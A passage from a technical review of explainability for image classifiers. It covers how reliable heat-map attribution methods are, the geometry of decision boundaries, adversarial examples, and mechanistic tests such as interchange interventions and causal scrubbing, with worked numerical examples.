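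This is a worst-case result, but two further findings suggest that the problem also arises in simple functions and trained networks. For the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods were near chance on images. However, the image experiments tested individual pixels, and most people read a heat map by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show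 how well the methods work on whole regions in trained networks.

The theorem does not apply to the gradient when changes to the input are small enough, because the gradient measures exactly the local slope. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing it by running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether changes of up to 5 per cent in ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method suits narrow questions. Cutting the source tag out of the horse photographs was also a direct test, and it needed far fewer runs because the researchers already suspected the tag.

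### What people learn from the maps

Heat maps could teach people how a network behaves even if they are poor guides to single pixels. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. While studying, some saw heat maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked visually striking regions and were unrelated to the network.

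Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. The first used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape. The third used ResNet-50's answers for kit foxes and red foxes, and half of those answers were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

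| Maps shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The standard computer test of a map deletes the highest-scoring pixels and records how fast the class score falls. Results on this test did not predict which maps helped people, and if anything, the maps that did best on it were less useful.

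Colin and colleagues propose that the fox maps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for. Snow and grass look different, so a bright patch on the snow reveals the rule, but a bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responds to a pointed ear, a broad one or a dark one. To support this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and the similarity was highest for the foxes. With only three tasks and one failure, the correlation is suggestive at best. The fox task also differed in other ways, such as how well people could predict the network's mistakes by any means.

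People can also easily recognise that snow behind a wolf is an irrelevant cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that nobody knows to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, planting a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the pictures. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes changed the label to the class with the planted cue more than 85 per cent of the time.

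On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the maps of a network that relied on the tag highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. But the maps of a normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

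On X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced different maps for the faulty and normal networks, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. This difference is of little practical use, because an engineer has no normal network to compare with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. The median dropped to 2, indicating rejection, only among people who had been warned and who saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores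 (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some may be effective at revealing unknown cues.

### Larger networks and smaller regions

Most of these tests used networks that are now old. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks, which might learn cleaner features, yield better maps. They used 11 networks with between 7 and 303 million parameters, five methods, and three collections of pictures in which people had outlined the relevant region. If the outline contains K pixels, their main score is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it.

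Across 90 comparisons of networks of different sizes within a family, the largest network had significantly better heat maps in 11. Another 31 showed a significant difference, but a smaller network did as well or better. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the effects were tiny. Pretraining on a large dataset helped in 15 of 60 comparisons and did not help in another 15 that showed a difference.

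The scores, all percentages, are low. For comparison, a map of random noise would score about the share of the picture that lies inside the outline.

| Pictures | Share of picture inside the outline | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1 | 19.5 to 37.7 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7 | 29.3 to 45.8 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4 | 0.9 to 3.3 |

For the collapsed lungs, the maps scored barely better than noise, although most of the networks classified the X-rays fairly well. Either the maps missed the evidence or the networks used evidence outside the outline, and we can't tell which from this score. A faithful map of the Fisher vector classifier's decision on a tagged horse photo would also have scored badly, because it would have highlighted the tag, which was not on the horse. The largest network in the study is far smaller than the 22-billion-parameter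 vision transformer that relied more on shape than texture, so the result is weak evidence about models of that size.

Other methods replace the scores with a minimal sufficient region, a small part of the input that is enough on its own to keep the label. Sufficient Input Subsets, an early method of this kind, removes input features one after another until the network's confidence drops. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the feature maps or image patches near the end of the network. Its algorithm, borrowed from software debugging, switches off half of these units. If the label stays the same, it discards that half and continues with the rest. If neither half can go, it tries smaller groups, and it stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the label. The heat map shows the units that are left. For example, if only the second and fourth of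 eight units are needed, the algorithm first discards units 5 to 8, then 1, then 3.

Khadka and colleagues compared the method with seven methods related to Grad-CAM on eight networks, and it gave the most faithful maps in 15 of 18 evaluations. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines 45 per cent more than those of the best competing method. It also reflects the network's decision more closely than a map of one logit does, because it checks which class scores highest.

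The algorithm still finds a location, and it can omit evidence that affected the result. In the car example, the wheel alone is enough for "car", so the algorithm would discard the window, even though the window is why "car" won so narrowly. The algorithm also would not distinguish the two-pixel networks A and B. At (1, 1), it keeps both pixels for both networks and never tests the blank picture, where the networks disagree.

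### Where heat maps are still useful

The evidence best supports using heat maps to find something to test. They work well when the possible cues look different and lie in different places, as the snow and the wolf do, and when someone then alters the suspected region and checks whether the label changes. When a visible cue is already suspected, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) recommend making maps for pictures that contain it, and for the class it is supposed to favour. Normal networks' maps also often highlighted the tag, so the final evidence has to come from removing the cue or pasting it into other pictures.

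A heat map that shows no suspicious cue is much weaker evidence that a network is sound. The cue may be missing from the pictures examined, or spread over the whole background, as a blur would be, and a score of zero does not imply that the network ignores a region. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem rules out that inference unless something more is known about the model. Rerunning the model without the rule would test this directly.

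## What do the decision boundaries of trained networks look like?

A network's decision boundary describes its behaviour for all pictures, whereas a heat map describes it only around one. Explaining why a network labels a photograph "car" and not "cat" means explaining why the photograph lies on the "car" side of the boundary. In networks built from ReLUs, the boundary has a simple form, and researchers can compute thin slices of it exactly. Most of what they know about its overall shape comes from measurements around real photographs.

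### Flat pieces

A neuron is on when its ReLU outputs a positive number and off when the output is zero. While no neuron switches, the whole network amounts to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Each on/off pattern therefore has its own linear rule, and the inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. Inside region $r$,

$$z_a - z_b = v_r\cdot x + d_r,$$

where the weights $v_r$ and the constant $d_r$ depend only on which neurons are on. The boundary inside the region lies where this sum is zero, so it is flat. Pieces in neighbouring regions meet at the edges, because the logits never jump.

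Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example of a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(y) and r = ReLU(−y). The second layer computes ReLU(q − p − r), ReLU(q) and ReLU(r), and the output is the first minus the second plus the third.

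At the input (1, 3), the first layer gives 1, 3 and 0, the second gives 2, 3 and 0, and the output is −1. The same neurons are on wherever y is greater than x and both are positive, and there the output simplifies to (y − x) − y = −x. At (3, 1), q − p − r is negative, so the first neuron in the second layer is off and the output is −y.

Suppose the decision is "yes" when the output is below −2. In the first region the boundary is the line x = 2, and in the second it is the line y = 2. The two lines meet at a right angle at (2, 2), where a neuron switches, and the decision is "yes" when both inputs are above 2. Six neurons could have 64 on/off patterns, but only seven occur in this network.

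Vision transformers do not have this form. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so their boundaries can curve smoothly.

### Counting the regions and slicing through them

If each region has one linear rule, it might seem possible to explain a network by listing its regions and rules. The number of regions rules this out. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but they found that the average depends on the number of neurons N and the number of inputs n, and not on depth. It is roughly

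$$\frac{N^n}{n!}$$

when N is much larger than n. A plane has n = 2, so a network with 60 neurons should divide it into about 60²/2 = 1,800 regions. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in planes through pairs of handwritten digits, and the numbers started near this estimate and changed little during training.

But the exponent is the number of inputs, and a small colour picture has 3,072 of them. A single layer with random weights and fewer neurons than inputs produces every on/off pattern, so such a layer with 1,000 neurons divides the space of these pictures into 2 to the power of 1,000 regions, a number with 302 digits. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions exactly is intractable for networks with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. With two hidden layers, it is hard in general to tell whether a network has more than one region.

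*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the regions and the boundary exactly, up to rounding, on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The method starts with a polygon in the space of pictures, for example one in the plane through three photographs. Each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into pieces. Within one piece, every neuron in the second layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it also switches along a straight line, and the method cuts the piece again. After the last hidden layer, it solves for the points in each piece where the two logits are equal.

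Humayun and colleagues found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a one-layer network with 8 million parameters. For VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, they replaced max pooling with averaging and then took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. On the same slice of digit pictures, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a slightly smaller convolutional network had 8,814. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so it cuts the slice many times.

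The method also produces pictures that lie exactly on the boundary. For a network that classified clothing, pictures on the boundary between tops and trousers had recognisable traits of both. For a digit classifier, some pictures on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, which suggests the boundary was in the wrong place. However, every picture on a slice through three photographs is a weighted mix of those three, so a slice leaves out nearly all the ways a picture can change. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists extending the method efficiently to slices with more dimensions as future research.

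### The shape of the boundary near real pictures

Other researchers gave up exactness to probe the full space around real images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether all the inputs with one label form a single connected region or many separate ones. They took pairs of inputs that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, gave the same label, and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. Their algorithm first tried a straight line. If this failed, it moved the midpoint to the nearest input with that label and repeated the procedure on each half.

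They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph with a slightly altered picture of something else, and a photograph with altered random noise. The algorithm found a path every time. Straight lines between two photographs stayed within the class about 80 per cent of the time, but mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside it. The areas are therefore connected but not convex, though this is an experimental result, since the algorithm only checked sample points along each path. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that straight lines within the "ship" area linked each correctly classified test picture of a ship to at least 220 others.

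Fawzi and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature in every direction at the point nearest to each of 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions estimated from 100 training pictures also had high curvature for pictures outside the training set, so these directions were largely the same from picture to picture.

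In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) connected the boundary to the training data by measuring the margin, the length of the shortest change that flips the label, while allowing changes only in chosen directions. In an artificial dataset with 100-dimensional inputs, one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the separating direction and 12.4 when changes could combine any of the other 99. It was 102 when changes were limited to three random directions that avoided the separating one.

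One experiment on real pictures separated image changes into low frequencies (broad patterns) and high frequencies (fine detail). A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had small margins for low frequencies and large margins for high ones. The network was then trained again with the two swapped in every training picture, so that information once in the low frequencies was now in the high ones. The small margins largely moved with the information, so they depended on the data and not just on the network's design.

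On CIFAR-10, the margins were similar at all frequencies. A network trained on pictures without the fine detail was insensitive to that detail, yet its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was only about 3 percentage points lower than that of a network trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals had come to depend on the fine detail, and scored just 27.45 per cent on pictures without it.

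Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along features that separate the classes. "Only" is a little strong, since large enough changes in the noise directions also flipped the label. The researchers note, though, that a purely linear classifier fitted to the same data would show some of this too. The result also depends on choosing suitable directions. In three random directions out of all 100, the median margin was 27.9, which did little to reveal that one direction was far more sensitive than the rest.

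### Whether training finds the same boundary again

Two networks can agree on nearly every test picture and still have different boundaries between those pictures. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how similar the boundaries are when a network is retrained. They trained each design several times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They then drew planes through 500 sets of three training pictures and recorded how often two networks gave the same label at 2,500 points on each plane. The table shows their results for standard training, in per cent.

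| Design | Agreement between two runs | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7 | 95.3 |
| VGG-19 | 80.9 | 93.1 |
| Small vision transformer | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5 | 82.0 |

Convolutional networks of different designs had similar boundaries, and wider networks had more similar ones. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which process image patches without convolution, had boundaries that differed from those of convolutional networks and from each other. The small vision transformer was also 20 points less accurate than ResNet-18, which may explain part of the difference. Somepalli and colleagues found very little structure far from real pictures. For example, one of their networks gave the label "bird" to every picture of random pixels they tried.

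In experiments that varied the width of ResNet-18, with 20 per cent of the training images given wrong labels, the decision boundary was least stable when the network was only just large enough to fit its training set. At about a sixth of the standard width, the class regions broke up into many small fragments, which changed from one training run to the next. At the standard width, the boundaries were smooth again, even though the network still fitted nearly all the wrong labels.

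Small changes to the data can also have a large effect. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset in which either of two features separated the classes perfectly. The first did so with a single cut. Along the second, the classes alternated, with one at positions such as 0, 20 and 40 and the other at 10, 30 and 50. When the size of the first feature was below 0.2, the network relied on the second and almost ignored the first. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the first. Accuracy was 100 per cent either way, so it did not show which feature the network was using.

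In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the boundary's surface area, which they call its volume because it has thousands of dimensions. The layer of points within a small distance ε of a surface with area V has a volume of about 2εV. To estimate the layer's volume, they pick 100,000 random points near the training pictures and count how many lie within ε of the boundary, using a fast search for a small change that flips the label. The search can miss such changes, so the estimate is a lower bound.

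The researchers expected better networks to have smaller boundaries. To test this, they trained small networks on three image collections and varied dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. For convolutional networks, the boundary area near the training pictures was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. But the boundary area midway between classes mostly rose with dropout, and fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks is stronger than these results support.

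### The last layer after long training

Decision boundaries are much simpler in the space of features that feeds the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network labels almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 convolutional networks on seven image datasets and tracked the feature values h that each network computed for its training images.

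Four changes happened together in a process called neural collapse. The feature values for all pictures of one class moved towards that class's mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between every pair. The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean. As a result, the network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the picture's feature values.

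The last point follows from the others. Take the common centre as the origin, and let $m_c$ be the mean of class c. Then

$$|h - m_c|^2 = |h|^2 - 2\,h\cdot m_c + |m_c|^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because all the means have the same length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest $h\cdot m_c$. If the weights are proportional to the means and the constants are equal, the class with the nearest mean also has the highest logit. The boundary between two classes is then the flat surface halfway between their means.

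The angles between the class means are as wide as they can be. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1). Two means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and with 1,000 classes every pair is just over 90 degrees apart.

Neural collapse describes the last layer almost completely, but it explains little about any particular decision. The same arrangement appears for digits, clothing and ImageNet photographs, and the "nearest mean" rule doesn't refer to features such as wheels or fur. A network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could both end up with this arrangement. The earlier layers move a photograph close to the "car" mean, and neural collapse doesn't explain what they compute to do so. The measurements were also made on training pictures from balanced datasets, and new pictures may not be as close to a mean.

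### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives it a different label. Geometrically, it is a point just across the decision boundary from a real picture. The same network also tolerates a good deal of random noise, which is possible because the input space has many dimensions.

If the decision boundary is flat, a random change of length r to a photograph with n pixel values typically moves the photograph only about r/√n towards the boundary, because most of the change runs parallel to it. For n = 3,072, √n is about 55, so random noise has to be about 55 times longer than the shortest adversarial change to have a similar effect.

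Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial changes also follow the few directions in which the boundary is curved. They measured what share of a change's length lay within 200 such directions. The share was 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial changes on two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.25 for random noise, which is what chance predicts for 200 directions out of 3,072. It was only about 0.1 for the difference between two photographs, so pictures of different things can be far apart and still differ little in the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

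Any explanation of a network's decisions has to account for this sensitivity. If the network labels an image "car" because of a wheel, the explanation should also cover why a faint pattern that leaves the wheel looking the same can change the label. One answer is that the pattern is real evidence about the class. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a conjecture, based on work by Ilyas and others in 2019, that most image collections contain some useful features that survive small changes and others that do not. Networks use both, while people may not see the fragile ones. The experiments with fine detail in CIFAR-10 fit this account, because the detail helped to separate the classes and the network depended on it.

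Two papers from 2025 attribute this sensitivity to how networks store features. They start from superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can change many features together. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1. Changing each by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the wheel value by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which was enough to bring the car photograph to the boundary with "cat".

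*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, because the changes act on many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it. It concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the idea in toy models and vision transformers. The arrangement of the overlapping features helped predict which classes were easy to attack and whether an attack on one network would also work on another. The experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary, and most of the insight comes from simplified models.

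The two accounts can both be partly true, but they explain the same flipped label differently. If the pattern is a fragile feature, a full explanation must include it among the features the network detects. If the pattern works through overlap between features, the list of features may already be complete, but the explanation must also describe how they interfere.

Training can also move the boundary farther from pictures along the directions used in attacks. Adversarial training makes a small harmful change to each training picture before the network learns from it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that this increased the margins most for fine detail, although the changes used for CIFAR-10 contained hardly any. After a ResNet-18 was trained further on just 100 altered pictures, its boundary was much farther from those pictures in the directions of the original attacks, while its overall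 accuracy stayed at 90 per cent.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is also an altered picture that gets a different label, but the alteration is realistic enough for a person to recognise. Researchers usually make one with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a lifelike picture. They search for numbers that change the classifier's label while keeping the picture as close as possible to the original. Because the generator produces only pictures that resemble its training data, the search is less likely to end in invisible noise.

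Editing an image can show what a heat map can't, such as which property of a fox's ear affects the label. If making the ear rounder flips the label and making it darker does not, the ear's shape matters for that picture. The experimenter has also tested this claim by running the network on the edited images.

However, the result depends on the generator. A counterfactual cannot show a cue that the generator cannot draw, such as a small source tag that it blurs away. The generator may also change several things together, for example lengthening a fox's ears and lightening its fur, and then it is unclear which change flipped the decision until someone tests them separately. A counterfactual also shows only one way across the boundary when there may be many, as there were for the photograph of the car.

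Counterfactuals can also fail to distinguish two networks. The nearest boundary point to (1, 1) is (0.75, 0.75) in both of the two-pixel networks A and B, so they have the same counterfactual for that input. They differ only near (0, 0), beyond B's second boundary.

Even a complete map of the decision boundary would not show how a network computes its decisions. Two classifiers whose logit differences are D and D³ agree on the label of every input, because D and D³ always have the same sign, but their outputs change at different rates. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves a more general version of this for an idealised two-class problem: exact knowledge of the boundary does not determine how sensitive a network is elsewhere. It also describes a way to fine-tune a network so that its hidden layers are most sensitive near the boundary, with a penalty for changing the logits. The fine-tuning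 changed the network's internal responses while keeping its outputs close to what they were before. Afterwards, for about 99.9 per cent of the test samples assessed, the hidden layers were no more sensitive at the sample than at the matching point on the boundary.

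## What would count as a mechanistic explanation of a decision?

To judge an explanation of how a network computes its decisions, we need a standard for what it must contain, and philosophers of science have developed one with biology in mind. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In the heart, for example, the chambers and valves are the entities, contracting and closing are the activities, and the organisation is the order in which these happen. The order in which the valves open and close explains why blood flows in only one direction, which a list of the parts would not explain.

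Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this idea to convolutional networks (XAI is explainable AI). The entities are neurons, filters and layers, the activities are steps such as convolution, ReLU and pooling, and the organisation emerges in training. Researchers uncover this organisation by splitting the task into smaller ones and finding the part of the network that performs each. They may then build a working model that reproduces the behaviour from those parts. Heat maps can help with the splitting, but Rabiza doesn't regard them as complete explanations. The analysis can stop at parts that nobody in the field finds puzzling, which for a network could be multiplication and addition, so it needn't reach the transistors.

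Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers match a method to each user and situation, and each method answers a narrow question. Together, the answers do not explain how the trained network works as a whole, so they are a poor guide to its behaviour on new inputs.

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, classifies a picture of an apple as a phone when someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label shows what CLIP relied on, but not why it relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons in the model that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these neurons makes it easy to predict similar mistakes with other objects and labels.

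A partial account of a network can still explain a decision, as long as it is clear what the account covers. Kästner and Crook call for "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained network. But in their own example, finding one kind of neuron was enough to explain CLIP's mistake, even though nobody had described the model's entire structure.

### Requirements for a classifier

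An explanation of why a network chose one class over a rival should therefore state:

- what each relevant part represents, such as wheels as opposed to any dark ring
- how the weights build each part from earlier ones, starting from the pixels
- how the parts together set the logit difference between the class and its rival
- what the network will do on new inputs, and what it will do if someone changes one of its parts
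- how much of the network's behaviour the account leaves unexplained.

The two-pixel network B is small enough to meet all of these requirements. One hidden unit computes directly from the pixels how far their total brightness exceeds 1, and the other computes how far it falls short of 1. The output is the sum of these two values, and the output minus 0.5 serves as the logit difference.

This account predicts "yes" for two dark pixels of 0.2 each, because their total falls 0.6 short of 1. It also predicts that switching off the second unit changes the decision from "yes" to "no" for the blank picture but leaves it at "yes" for the all-white picture. The account gives the exact output for every input, so it leaves nothing unexplained.

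A shorter account is that B checks whether the two pixels are equal. This is correct for all four black-and-white pictures. But if both pixels are mid-grey (0.5), their total is 1, both units output 0, and the decision is "no" even though the pixels are equal. If every shade of grey is equally likely, two pixels are almost never exactly equal, so the short account nearly always predicts "no" and is wrong for a quarter of all pictures. The share of decisions it leaves unexplained therefore depends on which pictures it is meant to cover.

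*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) expresses this as a formula. We choose a range of questions $q$ about the network, such as "What is the output for this picture if the second unit is off?", and decide how much each question counts. An explanation $e$ gives the answer $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures how far this is from the network's true answer $q^*$. The average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(q^*, S_e(q))\big].$$

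If even the best explanation of a certain kind has a high average error, that kind of explanation does not suit the network. The paper calls this lowest achievable error the residual risk and recommends always reporting it.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

An experimenter can easily test an account on new pictures, but has to intervene inside the network to test what the account implies about it. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a test succeeds. A simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

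*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that the network first computes x + y and then adds z, and picks a place in the network that might hold x + y. The researcher then tests the hypothesis with an interchange intervention, running the network on one input, the base, but replacing the activity at the chosen place with the activity that another input, the source, produces there. If the hypothesis is right, a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6.

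The swap between the recordings of rain and a vacuum cleaner was the same operation, but without a hypothesis about what the activity represented. A hypothesis makes the result much more informative because it predicts a specific output for every swap, whereas attribution would only give each place in the network a single number for its influence. Researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a layer's activity, but a probe may detect x + y in a place that has no effect on the output.

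A single successful swap proves little. If the chosen place held y + z instead, the result would also be 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the first hypothesis still predicts 12, but the second predicts 13. A full test would therefore cover every pair of inputs, or a million pairs for three digits from 0 to 9. That is impossible for photographs, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

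Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that we can work through by hand. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units with no ReLU,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and its decision is "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive.

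| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network gives the correct answer on every input. One hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input, h₂ stores the second, and the last step checks that both are 1. To test it, we use (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, and replace h₁ in the base run with its value from the source run. In the algorithm, this changes the first value to 1, and the second is already 1, so the answer should become "true". In the network, h₁ rises to 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the decision is still "false" and the hypothesis fails.

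It fails because each unit mixes both inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the same activity along two new axes, rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2.$$

Apart from rounding, y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. If we swap y₁ instead of h₁, y₁ changes from 0 to 1 while y₂ stays at 1. Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is then 0.08 and the decision is "true", as the algorithm predicts. All other swaps also succeed. The network stores the two inputs separately, but in combinations of units rather than in single units.

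The wrong hypothesis still scores 94 per cent, because swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source. But an accuracy figure means little without a baseline, and here a network that always output "false" would score 75 per cent, since "false" is the predicted answer for 12 of the 16 pairs.

In larger networks, Geiger and colleagues find the rotation by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. They call this method distributed alignment search. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found activity that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Although the interchange accuracy was 100 per cent, closer analysis showed that this activity consisted of separate representations of the two words and did not encode the relation between them.

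For the photograph of the car, a swap could help show whether the "wheel" channel responds to wheels or to any dark ring. We would run the network on the car but give the channel the value it has for a plate with a dark rim. If the channel responds only to wheels, its value drops and the label changes to "cat". If it responds to any dark ring, the value stays near 3 and the label remains "car". Researchers have already applied causal abstraction to computer vision, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

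### Replacing activity that should not matter

Interchange interventions mostly test whether a change has the predicted effect, while causal scrubbing tests whether changes that should have no effect have none. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activity is interchangeable. If a channel signals only whether a wheel is present, replacing its activity on one picture with a wheel with its activity on another such picture should make no difference. If the hypothesis leaves out a part of the network, replacing that part's activity with its activity on any other picture should make no difference either.

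The test replaces each part's activity with that part's activity on an input chosen at random from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It chooses a separate input for each part. The hypothesis passes if the network still behaves as it did before.

We can try this on the two-unit network with the input (1, 1). If h₁ stores only the first input, we may take its value from (1, 0) or (1, 1), and if h₂ stores only the second, we may take its value from (0, 1) or (1, 1). Three of the four combinations keep the decision at "true". The fourth combines 0.60 with 0.94, which gives −0.26 and changes the decision to "false", so the hypothesis fails again. With y₁ and y₂, every permitted replacement has the same value as the original, so nothing changes.

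Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance. One weakness is that vague hypotheses pass easily. The hypothesis that every part matters exactly as it is, for example, allows no replacements, so it passes perfectly but explains nothing. A good score is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

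### Thousands of accounts of one small network

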